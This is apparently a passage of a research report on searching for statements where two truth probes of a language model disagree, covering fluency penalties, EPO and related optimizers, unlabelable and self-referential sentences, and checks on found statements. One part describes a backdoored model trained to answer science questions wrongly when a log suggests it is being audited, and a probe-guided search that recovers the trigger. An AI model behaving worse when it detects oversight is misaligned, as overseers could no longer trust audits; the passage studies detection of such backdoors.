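Gibberish would be poor evidence about the probes even if someone could label it. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that most tokens in GCG prompts for a range of open models were rarer in the training data than the tokens in natural prompts. Simple classifiers could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, using only a few entries of the last token's activation. A truth probe is trained on ordinary statements, so its score on such an unusual activation is an extrapolation, and two probes may extrapolate differently for reasons unrelated to truth.

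### The penalized objective

With a fluency penalty, the search maximizes

D(t) − λ · C(t)

where the weight λ sets the price of unnatural text. At λ = 1, an edit that raises the cross-entropy by 1 has to raise D by more than 1 to be worth making. For a 12-token statement, a rise of 1 makes the whole text e¹², or about 160,000, times less probable. Most single swaps cost less. Replacing a word with one that is 1,000 times less likely raises C by log(1000)/12, or 0.58, plus or minus any effect on the words that follow.

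GCG can include the penalty when it shortlists tokens. The calculation is exact for a token's own log probability, because that is linear in the token's one-hot vector, but the effect on later tokens is an estimate. The gradient of the penalty takes more compute than the gradient of D because it passes through every layer of the scoring model, while the gradient of D starts at the layer the probes read.

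### Which model should score the text

The simplest choice of scoring model is the model being probed, because the search already runs it. Thompson and colleagues did this with Pythia-12B, but found that larger scoring models produced prompts that were easier for people to understand.

If the scoring model is not the probed model, it should still use the same tokenizer. The gradient of C has a slope for each entry of the scoring model's one-hot vectors, and the search adds these slopes to those for D. This works only if each entry stands for the same token in both models. Models from one family often share a tokenizer, so a search on probes for Llama-3.1-8B could use Llama-3.1-70B to score fluency. A model with a different tokenizer can still score finished candidates as plain text, but it can't help shortlist tokens.

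Researchers disagree about how well cross-entropy measures fluency. In *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from 0 to 5. Some sentences came from optimizers and some from the language model GPT-4o. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion for longer texts, of up to 100 tokens, from models pushed toward particular topics. Repetitive text often had a low perplexity, while fluent but complex text could have a high one. The share of distinct words tracked fluency more closely than perplexity did.

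The two results are compatible because the 80 sentences ranged from garbled to polished, which makes them easy to rank, and a single sentence has little room for repetition. A statement of about 12 tokens is closer to the single-sentence case. Cross-entropy should therefore be good at rejecting gibberish, but a weaker guide to which of two readable statements is better written. Graham and colleagues also warn that it favours generic sentences and depends on the model that computes it. A researcher could check the final statements with a second model, in case the search has exploited errors in the first model's probabilities.

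### Setting the weight

The best weight depends on the scale of the objective. Thompson and colleagues found that it varied a lot from one feature to another. The disagreement objective is easier in this respect, because probe scores in standard deviations vary by about as much as cross-entropy does. A weight near 1 is a reasonable first guess, but it can still go wrong, as these invented candidates show:

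| Candidate | D | C | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 1, only above C = 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statement | 0.2 | 3.0 | −0.70 | **−2.8** | 0.2 |
| Unusual but clear statement | 1.2 | 5.0 | −0.30 | −3.8 | **1.2** |
| Gibberish | 3.0 | 9.5 | **0.15** | −6.5 | −0.6 |

The researcher wants the statement in the middle row, which only weights between 0.4 and 0.5 select. A fixed weight of 0.3 selects the gibberish, while a weight of 1 selects a statement on which the probes barely disagree.

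The last column uses a threshold, which is an option in ADAPT, the optimizer by Cardoso and colleagues. The penalty becomes

λ · max(0, C(t) − τ)

so text with a cross-entropy below τ costs nothing. In this example, any weight above 0.5 now selects the middle row. The value of 5.9 is two standard deviations above the average for 12-token slices of the Pile. For truth probes, it would be better to set τ from the cross-entropy of complete statements, because random slices of text often start or stop in the middle of a sentence.

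A threshold also reduces a bias that is specific to truth probes. True statements tend to be more probable than false ones, as in Marks and Tegmark's data on cities, so a fluency penalty without a threshold favours true statements, at least among simple affirmative sentences. If the last word of a 12-token statement is 1,000 times less likely in the false version, the false version's penalty is 0.58 higher at λ = 1.

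The bias is worst if one of the probes tracks probability instead of truth. Suppose A tracks truth and B tracks probability. A statement that A labels true and B labels false has to be true but improbable, and the penalty makes such statements harder to find. The opposite disagreement requires a false statement that sounds probable, which the penalty makes easier to find. The two searches would differ in difficulty even if the probes' constants were set correctly. With a threshold, moderately improbable statements are penalized no more than probable ones, so the bias applies only to very unusual text.

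The weight can also rise during the run. ADAPT uses

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s(t − t_mid)))

at iteration t, where t_mid is the point of steepest increase and s controls how steep it is. With a maximum of 3, a midpoint of 12 and s = 0.5, for example, the weight is 0.02 at iteration 2, 1.5 at iteration 12 and 2.98 at iteration 22. The search can pass through broken text early on, which may help it replace words that consist of several tokens, and has to restore fluency later. The danger is that a late penalty may find no fluent text within one swap of the current one. Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT as a whole, so their results don't show how much the schedule contributes.

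*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search, with and without a fixed penalty for unnatural text, for new prompts that would make the model Vicuna-7B respond as it does to an original prompt. The searches started from GPT-4's guesses at the original. The penalty produced text with fewer strange tokens, but on 70 of 100 prompts the search without a penalty matched the original better. Restricting the vocabulary to tokens that occur in ordinary English, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, also reduced the number of special characters and had no significant effect on the match. For truth probes, such a filter is an easy first step, though it would also remove some foreign names.

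### Starting from fluent text

The starting text can matter as much as the penalty. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran GCG with a fluency term on 371 questions, starting from random tokens or from questions written by a language model. The random starts still produced strings such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". The written questions led to far more fluent results, although the model was less confident of the right answer. GCG without the fluency term also produced more fluent text from the written questions, but its results stayed much further from real questions.

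A likely reason is that a search from random tokens has to fix every word, and fixing one word in a broken sentence raises its probability very little. A search from a real statement only has to keep the text natural, which is another reason to start a disagreement search that way.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues also tried sampling instead of maximizing. They used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes a small random edit (a replacement, insertion or deletion) at each step. It always accepts the edit if the text becomes sufficiently more plausible, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on the change in plausibility. Plausibility here is the product of the two factors in Bayes' rule. Over many steps, the program visits texts in proportion to their plausibility.

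To sample statements that A labels true and B labels false, a researcher could use

p(t) · σ(s_A) · σ(−s_B)

where p(t) is the probability of the text and the probe scores are calibrated. The results would follow the same distribution as ordinary text from the language model after a filter that keeps each statement with probability σ(s_A) · σ(−s_B). They would be typical examples of disagreement, not extreme ones, which makes them a better guide to how the probes differ in practice.

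In the original experiment, a language model judged the sampler's question the most plausible of four on 329 of the 371 items. But the sampler started from fluent text, while the other three methods started from random text. When GCG with a fluency term had the same start as the sampler, it came close to the sampler on both fluency and confidence. The sampler accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits, and some of its questions were still odd, such as "was the and fought in ww1 together too?"

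### EPO: several weights at once

Evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), by Thompson and colleagues, avoids having to choose a weight in advance. It runs GCG on a population of prompts and selects each one with a different weight. The original experiments used eight weights from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. Adapted to truth probes, the algorithm is:

1. Start with eight texts. Thompson and colleagues used 12 random tokens for each.
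2. For each text, compute the gradient of its penalized objective and shortlist the 512 best tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one token with a token from the shortlist. This gives 256 candidates.
4. Run the model on every candidate to compute D and C exactly.
5. For each of the eight weights, select the candidate with the highest D − λC. The same candidate may win several places.
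6. Every 30 iterations, restart. Draw a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keep the text that is best at that weight and discard the other seven.
7. Stop after 300 iterations.

Restarts help the search escape dead ends. After a restart, the results get worse at first because the whole population descends from a single text, but they are usually better than before within 10 iterations. Letting one candidate fill several places also helped, and the algorithm did substantially worse when Thompson and colleagues required eight different winners.

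EPO's output is a Pareto frontier, the set of texts for which the search found no alternative that was better on one measure without being worse on the other. In one test, the objective was to make "grand" the model's next token. Its score was the amount by which the model's output for "grand" exceeded the output for the most likely alternative. These are three of the seven texts on the frontier:

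| Text | Score for "grand" | Perplexity | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the | −2.25 | 47 | 3.8 |
| Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 3.48 | 115 | 4.7 |
| Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 4.87 | 1,481 | 7.3 |

The second text scores 5.7 higher than the first and is slightly less fluent. The third scores only 1.4 higher than the second and is far less natural. At any penalty weight between about 0.6 and 6, the second text has the highest penalized score of the three. A researcher who has the whole frontier can see where the gains level off and choose a text after the run.

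The second text's cross-entropy is also within one standard deviation of the average for real text, but the text contains no claim. A fluency penalty favors probable token sequences, and fragments of real sentences are probable too.

Results vary between runs, especially at the fluent end of the frontier. Across 60 runs on one neuron, the highest activation with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. In informal tests, shorter shortlists made EPO converge faster but gave much less fluent text.

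### Random directions and real text

EPO's results on random directions in Pythia-12B show how much a search can depend on unnatural text. Its prompts scored well above the best match in 100 million tokens of real text only when there was no limit on their cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues set the limit at 6, about two standard deviations above the average for real text. Under that limit, the best matches from real text scored slightly higher than EPO's prompts, though the two distributions were similar. The limit didn't apply to the real text, so some of those matches may have been less predictable than EPO's prompts were allowed to be. This would explain part of the small difference, but not the disappearance of EPO's large lead, most of which came from unnatural text.

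For two linear probes on the same activation, disagreement depends on the direction w_A − w_B. If this direction behaves like a random one, a researcher who requires natural text could expect to find about as much disagreement by scanning a large corpus as by running a search.

A random direction is an imperfect stand-in for the difference between two trained probes, however. It mixes a little of every feature in the model, so no simple change of wording moves the activation far along it. Two trained probes may differ mainly in one recognizable feature, such as negation or attribution to a speaker. Search did better on targets of this kind. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.", and compared EPO's prompts with the 64 strongest examples in 500 million tokens. Even at a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to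 1.5 units more strongly than those examples by combining phrases that rarely appear together, as in "ie example, if".

If activations on ordinary text barely vary along w_A − w_B, however, that direction may be harder to reach than a random one. This would also limit a corpus scan, which can find only what the corpus contains. For example, a scan would probably have missed the contradiction between Jayabahu's two probes, because prompts for that artificial game don't occur in a general corpus.

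Another difference is that Thompson and colleagues pushed activations as far as possible, while a disagreement search can stop once both margins are large enough. The experiment is a good reason to try a corpus scan first, but it doesn't show which method would work better on a particular pair of probes.

### ContextBench and two extensions of EPO

*ContextBench* (ICLR 2026) is a set of 715 tasks for testing optimizers that have to produce fluent text. In 205 of them, the target is a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Another 500 give a short story in which the optimizer can change one sentence to make the model predict a different word later on. In the last 10, the optimizer has to find a hidden trigger, such as a password, that a model was trained to respond to with abnormal behavior.

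Graham and colleagues added two extensions to EPO that change several tokens at once. This lets the search reach fluent text that it could not reach by swapping one token at a time if every swap had to be an improvement.

Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts with their scores, and GPT-4o writes new versions. Some are grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, and others explore what the high-scoring prompts have in common. EPO-Assist adds the new versions to the population and continues the gradient search.

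Every 15 iterations, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, and keeps each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then replaces the rest.

The benchmark compares results whose cross-entropy is between 3 and 9. On features from Gemma-2-2B, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of features and a lower one on 37%. EPO-Assist did better than plain EPO on 57% and worse on 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. All three versions beat the strongest examples from a text corpus on about 95% of features.

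This looks much better for search than the result on random directions, but the comparison is unequal because sparse features respond to recognizable patterns and the limit on cross-entropy was much looser. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. One prompt that Thompson and colleagues found for the token "dog" had a perplexity of 6,718 and read `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The`. The two projects used different scoring models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a limit of 9 clearly allows text that nobody could judge.

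On the stories, EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 68.8% of tasks, but GPT-4o alone beat EPO on 87.5% and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. GPT-4o had an advantage because its instructions named the target word and EPO-Assist's didn't. If a researcher can describe the difference between two probes in words, asking a language model to write the statements may work better than a gradient search, which is more useful when nobody knows what the difference is.

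Some of the successes on the stories were shortcuts. In a sample of 20 stories, plain EPO inserted the target word in 8, compared with 2 for EPO-Assist. In one story about a healthcare plan, the target was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO added "shingles" and "fever", which made the word likely in its medical sense. A disagreement search could also exploit double meanings by finding a sentence that is true in one sense and false in another. The probes might then disagree only because the statement is ambiguous.

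EPO-Assist would transfer to truth probes with few changes, but the choice of rewriting model matters. On the stories, GPT-4o-mini wrote more fluent text than GPT-4o (average cross-entropy of 5.4 versus 8.5) but kept less of what the gradient search had found. EPO-Inpainting requires a measure of how much each token contributes, which a probe that reads a single activation at the full stop doesn't provide. Graham and colleagues left EPO-Inpainting out of their main story results for a similar reason. A program could instead replace each word in turn, measure how far D falls, and keep the words with the largest effects unchanged.

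The published experiment closest to a search on a truth probe is a follow-up on one of the models with a trigger. The model answered science questions wrongly whenever a system log contained signs that someone was auditing it. When EPO optimized prompts to make wrong answers more likely, it never found text resembling the trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger and used the probe's direction as EPO's target. The new prompts were much closer to the trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

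So a token search can follow the direction of a trained linear probe and find text with the intended meaning. This is more encouraging than the results for random directions. But the experiment used only one probe, and many different phrases can express the feature it targeted. A disagreement search has to raise one score while lowering another that usually moves with it.

### Does a penalty make the text easier to understand?

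Cardoso and colleagues questioned whether optimizers for internal features need a fluency penalty. Such a penalty might help the search avoid dead ends that exist only among gibberish. They tested this by running GCG with fixed penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 features, most of them difficult. Stronger penalties lowered the activations across the whole set, so the penalty hindered the search.

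The other argument is that people understand fluent prompts better. Three raters, one of them an author, compared prompts that GCG, GCG with a penalty of weight 1, and ADAPT had produced for 60 features. They saw an explanation of each feature and some real text that activated it strongly, but weren't told which method had produced each prompt. They gave a 1 if they could see no pattern and a 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the examples. Agreement between the raters was moderate (Krippendorff's α of 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

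The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than the others, and among plain GCG's prompts, those that activated the feature more strongly tended to be rated higher (a correlation of 0.645). Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any example in the dataset were nearly always understandable, even without a penalty.

A weight of 1 may have been a light penalty in this study because most of the 60 features came from Gemma's later layers, where activations are much larger than in the early ones. The study didn't include ratings for stronger penalties, which might have made the text more readable but would have weakened the patterns.

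The result probably doesn't carry over to truth probes, because the raters only had to recognize a pattern, and a few revealing words are enough for that. ADAPT's prompt for the Marvel films and magnets contained "Stark magnet first unveiled as the", which shows both topics clearly, but nobody could label it true or false. The purpose of a disagreement search is to get such a label, so a prompt that these raters would give a 5 could be useless.

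Text optimized without a penalty could still provide clues about how the probes differ. If many runs from different starting points add quotation marks or words such as "allegedly", the probes may differ in how they treat reported claims. The researcher could then write well-formed statements to test this. It would make sense to run EPO with a range of penalty weights, read the low-weight results for such patterns, and have only the high-weight results labelled.

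Even the high-weight results may not be suitable. In one of the benchmark's stories, EPO changed a sentence about a hiker to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." The sentence is fluent and clear, but outside the story nobody knows who "he" is, so it is neither true nor false. Raising λ won't fix this, because cross-entropy doesn't measure whether a sentence can be true or false on its own.

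## Keeping the result a statement that someone can judge

A disagreement search is useful only if its final text has three properties. The text has to be fluent, people have to understand it, and a labeler has to be able to settle whether it is true. These invented sentences show where the three come apart:

| Sentence | Fluent? | Understandable? | Can a labeler settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tourists have visited Oslo than I have. | yes | no | no |
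| She returned the ladder before the rain started. | yes | yes | no |
| Oslo is further north than Rome. | yes | yes | yes |

The first sentence sounds normal, but it gives nothing to compare the number of tourists with, and many readers notice this only when they try to explain the sentence. The second is easy to understand, but readers can't tell who "she" is or which ladder she returned.

Clear sentences can fail in other ways too. "Oslo is a beautiful city" is a matter of taste. "The number of trees in Norway is even" is presumably true or false, but nobody can find out which. "oslo more north then rome" is not fluent, but anyone with a map can label it. A fluency penalty therefore accepts some useless text and rejects some usable statements.

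If two probes give opposite answers about a statement that is true or false, exactly one of them is wrong, and we can use the statement's label to identify which one. If the text has no truth value, neither answer is correct. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) makes a related point about the logician Alfred Tarski's rule that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The rule makes sense only for meaningful sentences, and once sentences can refer to their own truth, a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless.

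### Sentences about their own truth

"This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction, even though it is grammatical, fluent and easy to read. If it is true, then it is not true, so it must not be true. But that is what the sentence means, so it is true after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* entry notes that some versions of this argument never assume that every sentence is either true or not true, so giving up that assumption isn't enough to avoid the contradiction.

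Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* (July 2026) applies the liar paradox to truth probes with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The probe is wrong whether it scores this sentence as true or false. English can describe any probe and its output, so Jansma concludes that no probe can be right about every English sentence.

Jansma also tried paradoxical sentences on a small, real probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 labeled sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores on the paradoxical sentences scattered with no clear pattern. It correctly scored other self-referential sentences, such as "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone did not cause the scatter. Jansma describes the probe as a toy example.

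Allowing scores between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem either. If "This sentence is not true" has a truth score of x, it should also have a score of 1 − x, so its score must be 0.5. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because a score of 0.5 or more would make it false and a lower score would make it true.

A disagreement search could plausibly end on a sentence like the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." That sentence is common in writing about logic, so a fluency penalty would not exclude it, and two probes that score it erratically will sometimes disagree.

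A sentence that names one of the probes poses a different problem, because it does have a truth value. For example, "Probe A labels this sentence false" is true if A labels it false and false if A labels it true. A is therefore always wrong about it, and B is right whenever the two disagree. B's correct label results from how the sentence is built, so it isn't evidence that B tracks truth. A program can avoid most of these cases by rejecting text that mentions a probe or contains phrases such as "this sentence".

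### Sentences built to divide two language models

The completed experiment closest to a disagreement search on truth probes compared whole language models. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) extended the earlier work on controversial images to text. They built pairs of eight-word sentences where two models disagreed about which was more probable, then asked people to decide.

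The nine models ranged from tables of two-word and three-word sequences (2-gram and 3-gram models), through two recurrent networks, to five transformers, including BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and GPT-2. For each pair of models, the search worked as follows:

1. Take a natural eight-word sentence from the website Reddit.
2. Pick one of the eight positions at random, while making sure that the search visits all positions equally often.
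3. Consider every word in a shared list of 29,157 as a replacement, except words already in the sentence. Common words such as "the" and "with" may repeat.
4. Find the replacements that leave the second model's probability at least as high as it was for the original sentence. Among these, choose the one that lowers the first model's probability most.
5. Stop when eight attempts in a row bring no improvement.
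6. Return to the original sentence and repeat the search with the two models swapped.

This search didn't use gradients. For the faster models, the program scored all 29,157 replacements exactly. For GPT-2, it scored only words to which the model gave a reasonably high probability after the preceding words. For the slower models, it estimated each replacement's effect from the model's prediction for that position and tested the most promising words first.

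In one example, the search began with "I need to see how this played out". When it lowered RoBERTa's probability without lowering the 3-gram model's, it produced "You have to realize is that noise again". Every three-word stretch of that sentence looks plausible, and a 3-gram model scores only stretches of that length. With the roles reversed, the search produced "I wait to see how it shakes out", which is good English but contains rarer three-word sequences.

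Golan and colleagues ran the search from 100 natural sentences for each of the 36 pairs of models. For each pair of models, they kept the 10 most controversial results, with starting sentences that ranged from improbable to highly probable. They also searched existing text for natural sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. One hundred native English speakers, split into ten groups that each saw different sentences, then chose the sentence in each pair that they would be more likely to encounter in the world.

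On randomly chosen natural pairs, the nine models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. Controversial natural pairs revealed many differences, with GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicting best. Synthetic pairs separated the models even more, and the 2-gram, 3-gram and weaker recurrent models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that a search can reveal differences that ordinary text does not, and that editing sentences can reveal more than selecting them.

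Golan and colleagues also asked people to choose between each synthetic sentence and the natural sentence it came from. People systematically preferred the original, even though one of the models assigned the synthetic version at least as high a probability. This was true of all nine models, including GPT-2, which predicted people's choices best overall. Requiring text to be at least as probable as a natural sentence therefore doesn't keep it natural. Current language models may be less prone to this error than GPT-2, but a search on truth probes should not rely on one model's probabilities alone.

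People could still give consistent answers about odd text. At least nine of the ten people in a group agreed on 60% of the pairs of synthetic sentences, compared with 37% of the controversial natural pairs. But they only had to judge which sentence was more likely, which is possible for any two strings of words. People can judge "You have to realize is that noise again" to be less likely than another sentence even though it can't be true or false.

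The search itself would carry over to truth probes easily. A researcher could start from a statement n that both probes label true and look for text t that solves

minimize s_B(t), subject to s_A(t) ≥ s_A(n)

This form never compares one probe's score with the other's, so the search works even if the scores are on different scales. The researcher needs a common scale only to decide how large the final margins should be. The researcher can also add a limit on cross-entropy as a second condition instead of choosing a penalty weight. But keeping the text a claim requires another kind of constraint.

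### Sentence frames with open slots

The tightest constraint is a fixed sentence frame in which only certain slots can change. Take the frame

[opening] [city 1] is [relation] [city 2].

The opening can be "It is true that" or "It is false that", or it can be left out. The relation can be "north of", "south of", "not north of" or "not south of". With a list of 200 cities, the frame produces 477,600 statements, all grammatical and clear.

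A program can also label every statement from a table of latitudes. It checks which city lies further north, reverses the label if the relation contains "not", and reverses it again if the statement opens with "It is false that". The researcher should leave out pairs of cities at nearly the same latitude and names that several well-known places share.

The search changes one slot at a time, tests every allowed entry and keeps the best. Testing all the alternatives for all four slots takes 401 statements, fewer than GCG tests in a single step. It replaces whole names, so it never has to pass through a half-changed city name. Here is an invented run that looks for a statement A labels true and B labels false:

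| Slot changed | Statement | s_A | s_B | min(s_A, −s_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Oslo is north of Rome. | 1.3 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| relation | Oslo is not south of Rome. | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| city 2 | Oslo is not south of Lima. | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| city 1 | Cairo is not south of Lima. | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Cairo is at about 30° north and Lima at about 12° south, so the final statement is true and A is right. B's score fell most when "not" entered the sentence, which is a clue to the cause of the disagreement. Statements in this frame can be labeled automatically, so the researcher can follow up by measuring both probes' accuracy on thousands of them with and without "not", which would give much stronger evidence than one statement.

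However, a frame can reveal only differences that its slots can express. If the probes differ in how they treat reported opinions, no choice of cities will show it. A researcher who doesn't know how the probes differ would need many frames or looser constraints.

### Looser constraints

The loosest option is to restrict the text to a list of allowed words. Golan and colleagues built their list from words that occurred at least 300 times in a corpus of 300 million words, so that every model had seen each word often enough. For truth probes, the list should also leave out words that often make a statement impossible to label true or false, such as "he" and "she", words like "here" and "now" whose meaning depends on the situation, question words, and words of taste like "beautiful".

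Limiting the number of edits keeps the text close to a statement that someone has already judged. If the search can replace at most three words of an eight-word statement with words from a list of 29,157, there are still about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ variants. Most are nonsense, but the unchanged words usually preserve some of the grammar. The limit also makes the result easier to explain, since at most three words can have caused the change in the probes' disagreement.

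Substitutions that preserve meaning also keep the original label valid, so a probe that changes its answer must be wrong about one of the two versions. But it is hard to know whether the meaning has stayed the same. Golan and colleagues note that earlier methods, which swapped in synonyms or changed single characters, often altered the meaning. A near-synonym that hardly affects a film review can easily change the truth of a factual claim, as when "most" replaces "many".

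Another way to keep a label is to leave a question intact and add text around it. In one experiment, researchers trained CCS probes on ordinary questions and tested them on the same kinds of questions with one of four additions. For two of these, they put "What is the incorrect answer?" before or after the question. For the other two, they mentioned the correct answer or an incorrect one at the start. They always compared the results with the correct answer to the original question.

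One of these additions, a request for the incorrect answer at the start of the prompt, cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 85% to 27%, while the CCS probe's accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%. The probe and the model's output disagreed on 24% of the unmodified questions, and the probe was right in 51% of those cases. With the request added, they disagreed on 70% of the questions, and the probe was right in 86% of those cases. A model that gives an incorrect answer on request is following instructions, so its low accuracy here doesn't mean it lacked the knowledge.

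The results varied between models. In DeBERTa, mentioning an incorrect answer first reduced the accuracy of the model's output, the CCS probe and a probe trained with labels to below 31%, so the probes failed along with the model. Although the experiment compared a probe with a model's output rather than with another probe, it shows that a few fixed additions can produce much disagreement on questions with known answers. A reader suggested replacing the handwritten additions with a gradient-based search such as GCG, which would be close to the search described here.

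A program could also filter candidates by asking a language model whether a stranger could judge each one without context. It could instruct a rewriting model like the one in EPO-Assist to produce only statements that meet this standard. A three-way probe, which labels statements true, false or neither, could also serve as a filter. Any filter inside the search has the same weakness as a fluency penalty, since the optimizer may find text that passes the filter but that people still can't judge. The filter should therefore run only occasionally, and people should check the final statements.

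### When the largest disagreement is trivial

Even well-formed text can reveal an uninteresting difference. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by finding the points where they disagreed most. They took one version's responses to real user prompts, ran both versions over them, and gave each token position the score

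KL / (H₁ + H₂)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two versions' next-token predictions differ, and H₁ and H₂ measure each version's uncertainty. Dividing by the uncertainties favours positions where both versions are confident but predict different tokens.

Kempf and colleagues sampled 20 short continuations from each version at the highest-scoring positions and asked another language model to describe the differences. Most concerned formatting or minor wording. For example, one version put double dollar signs around an equation where the other used single ones, and one marked its options with headings where the other used bold text. The formatting differences were real, since the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its responses and the older one in 0.7%, but they revealed little about how the two versions behave.

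The scoring formula may have contributed to this result. It divides by the model's uncertainty, which is often very low for formatting habits but higher for ideas, since the model can express an idea in many ways. This ranks formatting highest. The information value of a label is likewise higher when two truth probes give confident, opposite answers, so the probes might disagree most strongly over a capital letter or an unusual punctuation mark. Sentence frames prevent this by keeping the formatting fixed. In a freer search, the researcher has to check for it afterwards.

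### Checks on a statement that the search has found

Before asking people to label a statement, a researcher can run four quick checks:

1. Correct the spelling, capitals and punctuation. Do the probes still disagree?
2. Express the same claim in several other ways. How often do they still disagree?
3. Negate the claim. Does each probe reverse its answer?
4. Change one word at a time. Which words does the disagreement depend on?

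Spelling comes first because small errors can have large effects inside a model. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. In three models from different developers, this rotated the activation at the misspelled token by 43° to 56° on average but hardly changed its length. The effect faded to less than 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens.

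A rotation by an angle θ can change a linear probe's score by at most

‖w‖ · 2R sin(θ/2)

where R is the length of the activation. At 50°, the limit is 0.85R‖w‖, and at 5° it is 0.09R‖w‖. The actual change is smaller unless the activation happens to move along the probe's direction.

The fading does little to protect short statements, because every word is close to the probe at the full stop. When David and colleagues misspelled "France" as "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?", the activation at the end of the message rotated by 44.2°. In a separate test on longer text, the activations for two different prompts were only 34.6° apart on average. There, a typo 10 tokens before the end rotated the final activation by 4.7°, and changing the closing question mark to a slash rotated it by 26.4°.

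David and colleagues trained their probes to recognize malicious requests, not true statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found a related weakness in truth probes. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation, and trained and tested new probes on each kind of altered text. Probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on one set of simple statements, but the AUROC fell as the text became less probable. It also fell sharply when the statements were translated into French or Spanish, although the translations were no less probable. Since the probes were retrained for each alteration, the likely cause is that the model itself separates truth from falsehood less clearly in unfamiliar text.

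If correcting the spelling removes a disagreement, the misspelling probably caused it. To judge the result, the researcher needs a baseline for how often each probe changes its answer for no good reason, which they can measure by making similar small edits to a few hundred ordinary statements.

Paraphrases test whether the disagreement depends on the claim or on its wording. A language model can write them, but someone has to check that each one makes the same claim as the original. Haller and colleagues left paraphrases out of their tests because producing good ones automatically is difficult.

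The margins will usually shrink under paraphrase even if the disagreement is about the claim. A search picks the most extreme wording out of thousands, so part of that wording's high score is luck. Suppose s_A − s_B averages zero on ordinary statements, and the claim and its wording each account for half of the variance. Under a simple Gaussian model, if a statement has a difference of 2, its paraphrases would average only 1. Counting how many paraphrases still get opposite answers is therefore better than expecting the original margins. If the disagreement persists in 9 out of 10, the claim itself probably matters. If it persists in only 2, the probes may differ over a particular construction, which the researcher can test with a sentence frame.

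Negating a statement can expose a probe's mistake without a ground-truth label. Suppose probe A labels a statement true and probe B labels it false. If both reverse their answers for the negated version, they disagree consistently about the claim. If B labels both versions false, it must be wrong about one of them. This doesn't prove A right, because A could be wrong about both. The negation has to be exact. "Most cats like milk" and "Most cats dislike milk" could both be false, so the safest form is "It is not the case that most cats like milk."

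A failure on this check is more likely to come from a problem with the probe than with the model. When Haller and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on negated statements, it separated true from false about as well as before. *Truth is universal* (2024) describes a probe that learns one direction for truth and another for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This probe was 95% accurate at detecting lies that a language model told in realistic situations, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

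Replacing each word in turn and measuring the fall in D, as suggested for EPO-Inpainting, also shows which words the disagreement depends on. Melamed and colleagues similarly deleted one token at a time from optimized prompts and measured the change in the model's output. One token usually had a far larger effect than the rest, and it was often punctuation, in natural prompts as well as optimized ones. In "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", deleting the final full stop had about twice the effect of deleting "Tom".

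If the search started from a natural statement, the program can restore each original word in turn to find which changes the disagreement depends on. This is a better test than deleting words, because deletion usually breaks the sentence, and deleting the full stop removes the position that the probes read. If the disagreement depends on "not" or the name of a country, the researcher has a hypothesis to test on new statements, but if it depends on a comma, the statement is probably not worth labeling.

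People can then label the statements that pass these checks. They should be able to answer "cannot judge" as well as "true" or "false", so that they don't have to guess. A few control questions help identify careless labelers. Golan and colleagues included 12 pairs in which one sentence was a scrambled copy of the other, and replaced 21 participants who picked the scrambled version more than once.

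The researcher should also count the "cannot judge" answers separately for each order of the search. If most of the statements that A labels true and B labels false are unusable, the remaining labels will mostly come from the opposite search, and the two searches will no longer cancel out the labelers' bias.

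## What a search costs, and when reading a corpus is cheaper

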